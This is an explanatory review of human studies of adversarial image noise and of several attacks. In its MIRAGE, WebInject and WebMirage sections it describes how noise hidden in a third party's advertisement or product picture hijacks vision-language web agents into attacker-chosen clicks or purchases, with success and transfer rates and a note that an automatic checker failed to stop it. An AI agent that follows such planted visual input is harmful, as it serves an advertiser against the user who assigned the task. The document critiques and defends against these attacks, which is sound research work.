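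Detection rates can depend as much on the answers participants may choose from as on the images. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a small patch of a picture. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, saw altered and clean versions side by side and could answer "left", "right", "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They correctly identified 4.2% of the new patches and 94.5% of those from an older method. The difference between the methods is convincing, but the 4.2% can only be interpreted alongside the "both look clean" option, because participants who had to choose left or right would have been correct about half the time by guessing. Some participants might also have leaned slightly toward the correct side without being confident enough to report it.

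The pairwise user study of MIRAGE's dark-pixel noise asked which of two altered versions of an image looked worse. This kind of comparison can show that the noise is less visible in one version than in the other, but it may still be easy to see in both.

Warnings affect the results too. All of these studies told people, in one way or another, to look for changes, and none measured how often unwarned people notice noise. Someone scrolling past an advertisement is not looking for grain and would presumably notice less. Suspicion also makes people flag clean images. In the survey by Panebianco and colleagues, people who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher alteration scores to every kind of image, including untouched ones, though they ranked the attacks in the same order as everyone else. *IAP* attributes the few "both look adversarial" answers for its patches to suspicion that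 built up over repeated comparisons. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without results for clean images from the same session, whether the viewers are students, online workers or experts.

### An early test of noise steered by texture

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested whether placing noise in busy areas makes it harder to notice. They measured how busy an area is by its local entropy:

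S = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of the surrounding pixels that fall into each band of grey values. S is zero where all the pixels have the same grey value and high where the values vary widely. The attack added noise only where the entropy exceeded a cut-off. Brightness played no part in the rule, so a busy area could be light or dark.

The team made two altered versions of each of 80 photographs, one with noise everywhere and one with steered noise. Both attacks continued until the classifier was 99% certain of the chosen wrong label. This makes the comparison fair, because the effect on the model is equal while the strength of the noise can vary. Concentrating the noise usually requires larger changes. In a separate demonstration with random masks, the attack took 14 steps when the mask let through 43% of the noise on average, and 86 steps when it let through 4%.

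In the viewing test, 35 people saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs were identical, and participants almost always recognised these. On average, they called the pairs with steered noise identical more than half the time, and the pairs with noise everywhere less than half the time. The two averages differed by about 2.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

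The steered noise was much harder to see but not invisible. In one test by Göpfert and colleagues, people called steered pairs identical clearly less often than truly identical pairs. This contradicts the team's conclusion that people do not perceive the steered images as different from the originals. The team also noticed some remaining artefacts around strong edges. The study is good evidence that the placement of noise affects its visibility, but it does not test the effect of darkness.

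### What it takes to show that a change is invisible

A small or careless study can easily miss a real difference, so even if the test had found none, this would not have shown that the noise was invisible. The comparison of M-Attack with M-Attack-V2 has this weakness. Participants picked 30% of the M-Attack images and 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images, and the paper concludes that the two are equally visible. But with ten participants and the reported spread, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from M-Attack-V2 images being picked 7 points less often to 11 points more often.

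SCOOTER, a framework developed by Fazlija and colleagues, addresses this by treating an attack as perceptible unless the ratings show otherwise. Participants rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The analysis, called an equivalence test, starts by assuming that the ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points on average. An attack counts as imperceptible only if one test rules out that real images score more than 0.2 points higher and a second rules out that they score more than 0.2 points lower. A study with too few participants will usually fail the equivalence test instead of passing by default.

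The team used its first three experiments to set the margin and the sample size. The margin of 0.2 is based on how much the average rating of the same kind of real images varied by chance. The team also drew repeated random subsets of participants and found that 50 people per attack gave stable averages. Each person rated 50 real images, drawn at random from 2,966, and 50 altered ones, so on average a person saw both versions of only about one picture.

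None of the six attacks tested came close to passing. For the best one, AdvPP, altered images averaged −0.52 and real images 0.59, a gap more than five times the margin. AdvPP also lowered people's confidence in the real images, whose ratings averaged between 0.9 and 1.0 in four of the other experiments. When alterations are subtle, people start to doubt real images too, so altered images have to be compared with real images rated in the same session. The team also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a cheap substitute for people. It gave AdvPP's images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale.

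Checking the participants was essential, because careless answers would blur the difference between real and altered images and make an attack look less visible than it is. Before rating anything, people had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six obvious pairs. Six more items during the study tested their attention, using either heavily distorted pictures or a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people to obtain 346 usable sets of ratings. More than 100 failed the colour-vision test, although all had said they were not colour-blind. Many of them did not choose "I don't see a digit" when it was the correct answer, which suggests carelessness more than poor colour vision. A complete study of one attack costs about £215, which is little compared with the effort of developing the attack.

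SCOOTER's participants work at home, on screens and in rooms that the researchers do not control. This limitation matters more for dark-pixel noise than for the attacks SCOOTER was built to test, because room light strongly affects how visible a brightness step is in dark parts of an image. A test of dark-pixel noise would need to set the screen brightness and room lighting, or at least record them, and include some viewing in the dark.

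## MIRAGE: noise confined to the darkest pixels of an advertisement

MIRAGE, the attack that introduced the dark-pixel mask, targets web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in a browser by looking at screenshots and deciding what to click or type. Dai and colleagues assume an honest website that gives part of its page to outsiders, such as an advertiser or a merchant who uploads product pictures. The attacker controls one picture of about 300 × 300 pixels but can't change the page's code, the site's own buttons, the user's request or the agent's instructions. The attacker tries to make the agent take one particular wrong action next. In one example, a user asks the agent to add the series *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the advertiser wants the agent to click a "See All Where To Watch" button instead.

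Most of the tests used SeeAct, an agent that works in two stages. A vision-language model first describes the next action in words, based on a screenshot. The agent then matches that description to an element in the page's code and clicks it. MIRAGE attacks the first stage. The second stage can still select the correct element because it also uses the page's code, which the attacker has not changed.

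Dai and colleagues ran 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of browsing tasks on 137 real websites. They placed the altered picture in the stored 720p screenshots, where it fills about 10% of each screenshot. They counted a first-stage success if a sentence in the agent's response was close in meaning to the target action or named both the action and the button, so a sentence in which the agent declines to click the button could count. The rule for both stages is stricter because the final command must contain the exact action and element.

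With LLaVA-1.6 as the model, MIRAGE succeeded in 95.7% of tasks at the first stage and 90.4% at both stages. The drop was larger with Llama 3.2, from 95.0% to 70.2%. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent that chooses its action in a single stage, the success rate was 98.5%.

### How the mask chooses its pixels

MIRAGE scores each pixel with the usual brightness weights:

brightness = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

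The mask allows noise only in the darkest 30% of the "background pixels" in the attacker's region. Dai and colleagues do not explain how they separate background from foreground. If every pixel is eligible, the mask covers 27,000 pixels. The noise budget within the mask is 16 levels.

The paper calls the score "standard relative luminance", but it is a different quantity, which video engineers usually call luma. The relative luminance formula in *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, from the web standards organisation W3C, first converts the encoded values into light and then adds them with weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. MIRAGE's weights come from a television standard. The version published by ITU (2011), the UN's telecommunications agency, applies them to gamma-encoded signals without converting the signals to light. The standard also calls the result "luminance",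 so the confusion is understandable.

For greys, both measures give the same order, from darkest to lightest. For strong colours, they can differ a good deal.

| Colour | MIRAGE's score | Grey level that gives off as much light |
|---|---|---|
| Pure blue | 29 | 76 |
| Pure red | 76 | 127 |
| Pure green | 150 | 220 |

MIRAGE ranks pure blue as darker than a grey of level 50, although the blue gives off more than twice as much light.

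A flat background causes another problem, because many of its pixels have the same score. Suppose 20% of an advertisement is dark lettering, the other 80% is pure white, and all of it is eligible. The darkest 30% then has to include some of the white pixels. A program that takes every pixel at or below the 30th percentile would select the whole picture, while one that takes exactly 30% would need another rule to choose among the white pixels. Dai and colleagues do not describe how MIRAGE handles ties. A fixed upper limit on brightness would avoid the problem, but it would leave the attacker few or no pixels in a light picture.

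### The picture underneath the noise

Besides adding dark-pixel noise, MIRAGE alters the advertisement with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. It adds some noise to the original advertisement and has the generator restore it, while steering the restoration towards versions that make the agent give the target answer. The new picture should still look like an ordinary advertisement. Steering alone often got stuck on pictures that didn't work, so MIRAGE also rewards restorations that stray from the generator's usual path. It adds the dark-pixel noise on top of the restored picture and adjusts both changes together until the agent gives the target answer or the search reaches its step limit.

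The overall perturbation is not sparse, because the generator can alter every pixel in the region. The 16-level budget covers only the added noise, so a pixel outside the mask may differ from the original by more than 16 levels. MIRAGE also chooses the mask before the generator runs, so a pixel that was dark in the original may be lighter in the redrawn version.

Dai and colleagues explain the power of such a small region by the way these models distribute attention. The model divides the screenshot into pieces called tokens and gives each one a score s for its relevance to the text being processed. It then converts the scores into weights:

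wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, so raising the scores of some tokens takes weight away from the rest. If the advertisement supplies a tenth of the tokens and all scores are equal, it receives a tenth of the weight. Raising each of its scores by about 4.4 would give it nine tenths, because e^4.4 is about 81. An advertisement could therefore take most of the weight from the rest of the page, but the evidence that MIRAGE works this way is limited to a heatmap of LLaVA's attention for a single token of text, which the team offers only as an illustration.

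### What the ablation isolates

Dai and colleagues tested what each layer contributes by removing or changing parts of the attack and rerunning it on SeeAct with LLaVA. In these tests, success refers only to the first stage.

| Version | Success | LPIPS | Total variation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn picture, noise in the dark-pixel mask (MIRAGE) | 95.7% | 0.068 | 0.037 | 60 min |
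| Redrawn picture, noise over the whole region | 97.4% | 0.106 | 0.043 | 69 min |
| Dark-pixel noise alone | 73.6% | 0.060 | 0.038 | 53 min |
| WebInject reproduction, noise over the whole screen | 79.1% | 0.275 | 0.066 | 50 min |

The paper uses the label "w/o RP" (without "residual perturbation") for the version with noise over the whole region. The caption makes clear that this version has more noise than the one confined to the darkest pixels, although the label sounds as if it had none.

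Comparing that version with the full attack isolates the effect of the mask, which lowered the success rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about three tasks out of 163, and lowered LPIPS by 36%. The drop in success could easily be chance. The team averaged the results over five runs but did not report how much the runs varied. In this setting, at least, leaving 70% of the region free of added noise seems to reduce the attack's success very little.

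That may be because redrawing the picture accounts for so much of the attack's success. With the mask in place, redrawing raised success from 73.6% to 95.7%, while LPIPS rose only from 0.060 to 0.068. Both versions with a redrawn picture also have success rates close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The team did not test noise over the whole region without the redrawing, so there is no way to tell how much the mask reduces the success of an attack that relies on noise alone. They also did not test the redrawn picture without added noise.

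The LPIPS scores are not proportional to the number of noisy pixels. Removing noise from 70% of the region lowered LPIPS by 0.038, so if the scores were proportional, noise over the whole region would add about 0.054 and noise in the mask about 0.016. Dark-pixel noise alone scored 0.060, nearly four times as much. One likely reason is that the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. When the redrawn picture has already brought the attack close to success, the noise may not need to reach full strength. The versions would then differ in noise strength as well as location, which would make their scores hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the average strength.

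Even at equal strength, the lower LPIPS could come from having fewer noisy pixels alone, as with PSNR. Dai and colleagues did not include a control with the noise in a random 30% of the pixels, or in the 30% with the busiest surroundings. They also say the visual gain is greatest when the original picture is dark, as one would expect if darkness hides noise, but they give no separate figures for dark and light pictures.

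### Dense noise over the whole page

The main dense-noise comparison is with *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025). In the original version, the attacker controls the page's source code and adds noise of up to 16 levels to everything the browser displays. *WebInject* calls changes of this size stealthy because earlier papers did, and does not test whether people notice them.

No official code was available, so Dai and colleagues wrote their own version. It performed far worse than the original on the same models, though the tasks were different.

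| Model | MIRAGE, first stage | MIRAGE, both stages | WebInject reproduction, first stage | WebInject reproduction, both stages | WebInject, original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% | 75.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% | 97.2% |
| Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% | 59.5% | 41.7% | 97.0% |

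The original and the reproduction also measured success differently. Wang, Bloch and colleagues required the agent to output a click at an exact point on the screen, while SeeAct's first stage describes the action in words. A sentence such as "Click the 'See All Where To Watch' button" is longer than a pair of coordinates and may be harder to force. Too little computation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the reproduction ran for 5,000 steps and the original for 2,500.

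There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the low figures. A full-screen attack that can change every pixel by up to 16 levels can use any noise that fits inside the dark-pixel mask. The best full-screen noise is therefore at least as effective as the best dark-pixel noise on the same screenshot. When a full-screen attack succeeds on only 34.4% of tasks, the search may have failed to find noise that works. This argument doesn't cover the redrawn picture, whose changes can exceed 16 levels, so MIRAGE as a whole could still beat any dense noise within that limit.

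Without the redrawing, dark-pixel noise succeeded on 73.6% of tasks on LLaVA, only 5.5 points below the reproduction of WebInject, which could change 34 times as many pixels. But a better reproduction might have widened the gap. WebInject also covers ten times the area and has no mask within it, so the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect on success or image quality.

The LPIPS gap, 0.275 against 0.068, has the same problem, and Dai and colleagues do not say whether they measured it over the whole screenshot or only over the attacker's region. The region seems more likely. The version with noise across the region scored 0.106. If that score covered the whole screenshot, the region itself would need to average about 1.1, which is very high for a picture that still looks like the original.

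### Fainter noise instead of a mask

An attacker could also make dense noise less visible by weakening it. Dai and colleagues did not try this, but a later attack on web agents gives some idea of the result. WebMirage, a separate method despite its name, spreads noise over the whole of a third party's picture without redrawing it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested it on shopping tasks at three noise budgets, again with SeeAct. Averaged over five models, the browser made the click the attacker wanted in 73.2% of cases at a budget of 8 levels, 93.8% at 16 and 98.9% at 32.

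Halving the strength of dense noise reduces L2 by about as much as keeping full-strength noise in only 30% of the pixels. Halving the strength lowered WebMirage's success rate by about 21 percentage points, while the mask lowered MIRAGE's by fewer than 2. However, MIRAGE also had a redrawn picture to make up for the missing noise, and WebMirage did not. Without the redrawing, MIRAGE's dark-pixel noise succeeded 73.6% of the time, almost exactly the rate of WebMirage at 8 levels.

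The near-match is partly luck. The models and tasks differ, and WebMirage faced a harder test in two respects, because Han and colleagues counted only clicks that the browser carried out and designed the picture to work in different positions on the page. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a dark-pixel mask preserves more success than weaker noise does. Weaker noise is known to be harder for people to see, since their sensitivity to the noise of M-Attack-V2 fell by half when its budget dropped from 16 levels to 8. No one has measured how much the mask reduces visibility. Han and colleagues did not test visibility with people either.

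### Thirty people and 300 votes

To evaluate MIRAGE as a whole, Dai and colleagues showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots side by side, one altered by MIRAGE and the other by a competing attack, and asked which appeared malicious. Each participant judged ten pairs, two for each of five competitors, for a total of 60 votes per competitor and 300 overall.

| Competing attack | Votes against the competitor | Votes against MIRAGE |
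|---|---|---|
| Naive Attack | 54 | 6 |
| Context Ignoring | 59 | 1 |
| Popup Attack | 52 | 8 |
| EIA | 58 | 2 |
| WebInject reproduction | 55 | 5 |

The team reports in the text that participants flagged MIRAGE only 8 times "across all trials", but the entries in the table add up to 22. Eight is the count for the Popup Attack alone, so the team probably reported the largest entry instead of the total. The correct share of the votes is 7.3%, not 2.7%. MIRAGE still does better in every comparison by a wide margin.

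Most of those wins are not evidence about noise, because four of the five competitors put visible text on the page, some of it in a pop-up window. A screenshot with a strange instruction printed across it looks more malicious than one without. Only the WebInject comparison is between two kinds of noise. In it, 30 people each voted twice, for a total of 60 votes on two pairs of screenshots. With so few screenshots, the result could depend heavily on which ones the team chose.

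Participants could also have recognised WebInject every time without looking at the advertisement. Its noise covers the whole screen, including the plain white areas and the space around the text, where the threshold curve of Chou and Li allows a change of only about 6 levels. MIRAGE changes only the advertisement. Dense noise confined to the same 300 × 300 pixels, or noise in the brightest 30% of them, might have done just as well against WebInject.

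The wording of the question also matters, because a person may notice grain in an advertisement but attribute it to poor compression.

No participant compared masked and unmasked noise in the same advertisement. The claim that the dark-pixel mask makes noise less visible to people therefore rests on LPIPS, the team's impression of the pictures, and the general assumption that noise is harder to see in dark areas.

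### Light backgrounds, other screens and other models

In one screenshot that Dai and colleagues show, the area altered by MIRAGE stands out as an obvious patch on a plain, light background. The rule for choosing pixels makes this likely, since the noise can be about three times the Chou–Li threshold if the darkest eligible pixels in a flat area are at level 230. The redrawing may also contribute, because small irregularities show up easily on a plain surface. The team concludes that the attack is best hidden in "complex, dark-colored imagery", but this combines texture with darkness and so does not show which of them hides the noise. The attack's stealth therefore depends on the advertisement, and many advertisements are light and simple.

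MIRAGE also becomes less effective when the agent uses a different screen resolution from the one the attacker prepared for. Dai and colleagues give no figures for the drop. They expect that varying the resolution while computing the perturbation would solve the problem, but did not test this. The advertisement's size relative to the screen may explain part of the drop. An advertisement of 300 × 300 pixels fills about 10% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot but only 4.3% of one at 1920 × 1080. When Han and colleagues varied the area and computed a new perturbation for each size, WebMirage succeeded in 97.4% of cases at 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. MIRAGE's main results are for advertisements at the larger end of this range.

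The path from an uploaded picture to the agent's screenshot can also alter the noise. Wang, Bloch and colleagues found that noise computed directly on a screenshot never worked after the page had passed through a monitor's colour profile, a table of corrections that slightly changes colour values, so they trained a separate network to predict those changes. The published MIRAGE method has no such step, so its results may not hold for agents whose screenshots are colour-corrected.

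Websites often compress the pictures they receive. In tests by Han and colleagues, ordinary JPEG compression lowered WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%. Dark-pixel noise may be more fragile, because noisy pixels often sit next to untouched ones, and JPEG discards much of this fine detail. Compression would also spread the remaining noise into pixels outside the mask.

All the success rates above depend on access to the model's internals. Dai and colleagues also computed perturbations on one model and tested them on others, including the closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. MIRAGE's success rate at both stages averaged 10.5%, ranging from 8.4% to 14.6%. The WebInject reproduction averaged 4.1%, while the two attacks that write a plain-text instruction in the advertisement averaged 8.9% and 9.7%, close to MIRAGE. When the attacker lacks access to the target model's internals,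 MIRAGE's extra computation makes the picture less conspicuous but barely raises the success rate over plain text.

WebMirage's success rate between model families was also low, at 4.5% to 23.8%, but it rose to between 81.2% and 93.5% when the new model was an update or close relative of the old one. An attacker who knows an agent's model family may not need to know the exact version. The models MIRAGE attacked directly were small open ones from 2024 and early 2025, and neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026.

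### Asking before the agent acts

Dai and colleagues recommend that people confirm a web agent's critical actions themselves instead of letting it work unsupervised. This protection does not depend on anyone noticing the noise. A user who requested one product can see that something has gone wrong when the agent asks them to approve buying another.

Automatic checks have more difficulty catching the attack, because the hijacked action often looks ordinary. Han and colleagues tested WebGuard, which estimates the risk of an action before the browser carries it out, and it did not reduce WebMirage's success at all. Once an agent had chosen the attacker's item, it usually completed the purchase or booking. Login pages were the most common obstacle, stopping 115 of the 265 runs in which the agent chose the item but did not finish.

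Confirmation works only for actions someone has classed as critical. A purchase would probably qualify, but a click on "See All Where To Watch" probably wouldn't, even though the click is all that an advertiser paid by the click needs.

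## IMPASTO: noise weighted by brightness to protect artworks

Someone can imitate an artist's style by training a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion a little further on a few of the artist's pictures, a process called personalisation. If the artist adds adversarial noise to the pictures before posting them, the imitations can come out distorted. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes IMPASTO, which varies the strength of this noise across the picture to make it less visible.

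IMPASTO attaches to existing protection methods, which compute the noise by projected gradient descent. One of them, PhotoGuard, targets the encoder that compresses a picture into a numerical code for Stable Diffusion. It looks for noise δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖²

where x is the artwork, y an unrelated picture and E the encoder. The model then receives a code that resembles the wrong picture. Another method, AdvDM, increases the model's error at removing noise, the task on which it trains.

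Ahn and colleagues measure protection mainly by FID, a distance between two sets of pictures, computed from the average and spread of their neural-network features. They compare the original artworks with the imitations, so a higher FID means stronger protection. They acknowledge that FID is unreliable for small sets. Their figure for IMPASTO on the same paintings is 281.0 in one comparison and 279.3 in another, so a difference of one or two points means little.

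### Noise in only part of the picture

The team first tried a hard mask, which confined the noise to the centre of the picture or to a face. When they personalised a model with the common DreamBooth technique, it could still learn the style from the untouched areas. On paintings, partial protection gave an FID of 260.2, compared with 299.1 for noise over the whole picture. The partial version also had less noise in total, so its lower FID may not be due only to where the noise was placed.

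This result does not rule out a dark-pixel mask, because scattered pixels leave fewer large areas untouched. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid, so each cell corresponds to about 8 × 8 pixels. Noise in a random 30% of the pixels would put about 19 noisy pixels in the average cell, while a central mask leaves many cells with none. But dark pixels are not randomly scattered. In a portrait of someone in a black coat against a pale sky, a dark-pixel mask would leave the sky untouched, much like the masks that failed.

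Partial protection makes more sense when the owner wants to protect one thing in the picture, such as a face. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes VCPro, a method in which the owner marks the area to protect. The noise can still fall anywhere, but VCPro uses the mask to increase the model's error inside the marked area and reduce it outside. Protection became much weaker when Mi and colleagues stopped reducing the error outside. They report an FID of 27.04, compared with 96.24 for earlier noise. Their FID measures how far the protected pictures are from the originals, so lower is better. Some of that gain may come from VCPro looking for the weakest noise that works instead of the strongest noise the limit allows.

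### A weight for every pixel

IMPASTO lets every pixel change but penalises changes more heavily where people should notice them more easily. It gives each pixel i a weight Mᵢ, which is highest where a change is most visible, and adds this penalty to the attack's objective:

(Σᵢ |Mᵢ · δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Ahn and colleagues use the L∞ version, in which the penalty is the largest weighted change. A change of 10 levels at a weight of 1 incurs about the same penalty as a change of 16 levels at a weight of 0.61.

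Continuous weights reduced the noise to about half its strength on average, so IMPASTO sorts the pixels into four groups with weights of 1, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.61. These weights vary much less than the perceptual models they are based on. The Chou–Li curve, which IMPASTO uses for brightness, allows a change nearly seven times as large at black as at mid-grey, but IMPASTO's largest weight is only 1.6 times its smallest.

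The published formulas use the map inconsistently. The paper includes it in the penalty but also multiplies the noise by it to produce the final picture. Taken literally, this multiplication would make the noise strongest where people notice it most. The rest of the paper describes the opposite, so the formula probably omits a step that inverts the map.

The brightness map also treats light areas differently from a dark-pixel mask. The Chou–Li threshold rises towards both black and white, and white has the same threshold as a grey of about level 86. IMPASTO sorts pixels by threshold, so it treats the two alike. In a watercolour with few dark areas, the blank paper could therefore receive some of the strongest noise, whereas a dark-pixel mask would leave it alone.

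### Five maps compared

Ahn and colleagues compared the brightness map with four others, using PhotoGuard on paintings in every test. A lower DISTS score means the picture is closer to the original.

| Map | Where it allows more noise | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform noise) | Everywhere equally | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| Brightness | Very dark or very bright areas | 0.175 | 284.7 |
| Contrast masking | Areas where brightness changes sharply | 0.169 | 280.8 |
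| Contrast sensitivity | Fine detail, such as edges | 0.172 | 273.2 |
| Standard deviation | Areas with a large spread of values | 0.171 | 277.7 |
| Entropy | Areas with a complex mix of values | 0.174 | 277.3 |

Of the five maps, the brightness map kept the most protection and improved quality the least. The differences in quality are small, since every map lowered DISTS by 17% to 20%. Contrast masking had the best DISTS score and the second-highest FID.

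The team suggests that brightness weighting preserves protection because many artworks are mostly very light or very dark, which keeps the noise strong over large areas. Some of these areas, such as skies, are smooth, so noise is easy to see there. This would explain both results, but only if the four groups of weights contain unequal numbers of pixels. If each group contains a quarter of the pixels, the average weight is about 0.80 whichever map is used. The groups might be unequal in pictures with large flat areas, where many pixels have the same threshold.

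Weaker uniform noise is a fairer comparison than full-strength noise. At reduced strength, PhotoGuard scored 0.181 on DISTS and 277.6 on FID, and the brightness map did better on both.

### A random map as a control

To test whether the location of the noise matters, the team replaced the perceptual map, which in this test combined all five maps, with random weights. MIRAGE's ablation lacked this control. The team ran the comparison twice, once with the map alone and once with IMPASTO's other components added.

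| Version | DISTS, perceptual map | DISTS, random map | FID, perceptual map | FID, random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 0.171 | 0.170 | 286.8 | 278.1 |
| Map with other components | 0.159 | 0.158 | 279.3 | 268.1 |

Placing the noise where people should be less sensitive to it made the pictures no closer to the originals, as measured by DISTS, than placing it at random. The improvement over uniform noise must therefore come mostly from the lower overall strength and the penalty. The perceptual map improved protection, though, by about 9 points in one comparison and 11 in the other. Ahn and colleagues suggest that perceptual maps may also pick out areas that matter for style, such as complex textures.

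This result is surprising for a method based on human perception. DISTS may miss differences that people would see, especially because it tolerates changes in texture, but the team did not ask people to compare the random and perceptual maps. They also did not test a random map against brightness weighting alone. The experiment therefore suggests that careful placement makes the noise more effective, but it provides no evidence that noise is harder to see in dark areas.

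### Adapting the noise to each picture

The best map varies from one artwork to another, so IMPASTO combines the five separately for each picture:

M = Σₖ softmax(ω)ₖ · Mₖ

The softmax function turns the adjustable numbers ω into positive shares that add up to 1. Every four steps, IMPASTO adjusts the shares to reduce the penalty while keeping the protection objective close to its value under a plain average of the maps. Adjusting the shares this way gave a DISTS of 0.171 and an FID of 286.8, slightly better than brightness alone on both measures. The plain average gave 0.170 and 277.9. Choosing the shares before computing any noise gave an FID of 282.5, which suggests that the best combination depends partly on the noise.

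Three further penalties discourage changes in LPIPS features, coarse detail and how closely the picture matches the phrase "Noise-free image". Together they lowered DISTS to 0.159 but also reduced FID to 279.2.

IMPASTO also adjusts the strength of the noise for each picture, because some artworks are harder to protect than others. When the team applied PhotoGuard to 20 artworks, some of the protected pictures were as easy to imitate as the unprotected ones. Running a full personalisation to measure the difficulty would take too long, so IMPASTO passes the original and protected pictures through a few steps of a diffusion model and compares the results using LPIPS. The paper contradicts itself on what a large difference means, describing it first as a sign that the picture is easy to protect and then as a sign that it needs more protection. The adjustment changed the results only slightly,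 to 0.157 on DISTS and 281.0 on FID.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, confirmed that difficulty varies widely. In their tests, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs. IMPASTO's difficulty estimate only slightly improved their predictions of how well a given artwork would be protected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.19 with it, 0.21 when they assumed the average for every artwork, and 0.17 with their own predictor.

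Ahn and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare protected pictures made with and without IMPASTO, using the original as a reference, and choose the better-quality one. In a separate comparison, participants chose the lower-quality imitation. They answered eight questions about PhotoGuard and nine about AdvDM, and the team reports that the votes confirmed IMPASTO's advantage. Participants judged the complete method, including the extra penalties and the adjustment for difficulty, so the votes don't measure how much brightness weighting contributed.

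### Compression, blur and added noise

An imitator may process the pictures before training on them, deliberately or not. The team tried JPEG compression at quality 40, slight blurring and random noise of about 5 levels. All three weakened every protection method tested, and methods with IMPASTO held up about as well as those without it.

Blurring was the exception and weakened IMPASTO more than PhotoGuard. At similar picture quality, blurring lowered IMPASTO's FID from 279.3 to 274.6 and PhotoGuard's from 274.4 to 273.5, reducing IMPASTO's lead from about 5 points to 1. The team attributes the loss to IMPASTO's very weak noise in areas where changes are easy to see. The printed blur setting, a standard deviation of 0.02 in a 3 × 3 window, is probably a misprint, since it would leave a picture unchanged if measured in pixels.

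### Removing the noise with ordinary image models

Until recently, imitators needed specialised tools to remove protective noise more thoroughly. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary image-to-image models can do it. These models redraw a picture according to a written instruction, which can be as simple as "Denoise the image". The new version resembles the clean images they were trained on, so faint patterns that don't belong to the picture tend to disappear.

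The study covered six protection schemes, but not IMPASTO. Three are watermarks, one helps owners trace the use of their pictures in training, and one protects faces against manipulation. The sixth, Mist, is much closer to IMPASTO because it adds noise to prevent style imitation, and Ahn and colleagues added IMPASTO to it and four other methods.

Pleimling and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. Van Gogh was among a classifier's top three predictions for only 1.3% of the resulting imitations. Cleaning the paintings with FLUX, an openly available image model, raised this to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a specialised tool. Even after cleaning with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top prediction for only 4.1% of the imitations. It is unclear how much of that shortfall is due to remaining noise, because there is no figure for unprotected paintings.

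*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to IMPASTO. It used FLUX to imitate artworks protected by PhotoGuard, the method used in IMPASTO's map comparison. Ahn is also the lead author of the IMPASTO paper. The table shows how closely the imitations matched the originals in style, so lower values mean stronger protection.

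| Processing before training | Unprotected artworks | PhotoGuard, budget of 12 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.252 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0.398 | 0.445 |
| FLUX | 0.362 | 0.356 |

Protected artworks cleaned with FLUX were almost as easy to imitate as unprotected ones cleaned the same way. JPEG compression alone removed PhotoGuard's protection in this test.

IMPASTO would probably be vulnerable too. It changes the location and strength of PhotoGuard's noise, but the noise still misleads the same encoder, and none of IMPASTO's additions are designed to survive redrawing. Stronger noise offers limited help. Kang and colleagues tested a cleaning method that adds random noise and then enlarges the picture with an AI upscaler. Even with protective noise of up to 18 levels, the best single protection method kept only about half of the artworks above the researchers' threshold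 for adequate protection.

Specialised tools for removing protective noise have also improved. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on public pictures, without access to any protected ones. It made images much easier to edit when they had been protected by any of six methods, including four of the five that IMPASTO can modify. The tests measured editing rather than style imitation, but removing the noise leaves the owner with no further protection against either.

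Designing noise that survives cleaning is difficult. Pleimling and colleagues included an image-to-image model when computing the noise for the face-protection scheme, but only about 17% of the test pictures then resisted removal. Coarser noise may work better. The protective noise in *BlurGuard* (2025) relies little on fine detail and, unlike the other protections, remained effective against all seven cleaning methods tested. IMPASTO, by contrast, includes a penalty on coarse changes to make the noise less visible. This pushes the noise into the fine detail that blurring and compression tend to remove.

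## CornerSearch and its successors: a few changed pixels in busy areas

The main alternative to hiding noise in dark areas is to hide it in busy ones. Croce and Hein (2019) did this in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* with attacks that change very few pixels. In one example, an attack that could change each pixel by any amount altered only 0.04% of a photograph's pixels, but the changes were plainly visible. Another version altered 2.7% of the pixels in the same photograph, and they judged the result imperceptible.

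### Three versions of one attack

CornerSearch needs the model's score for every label but not its gradients, so it works as a black-box attack. It first changes one pixel at a time to each of eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 255. These colours are the corners of the colour cube, which give the attack its name. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph requires about 400,000 such trials.

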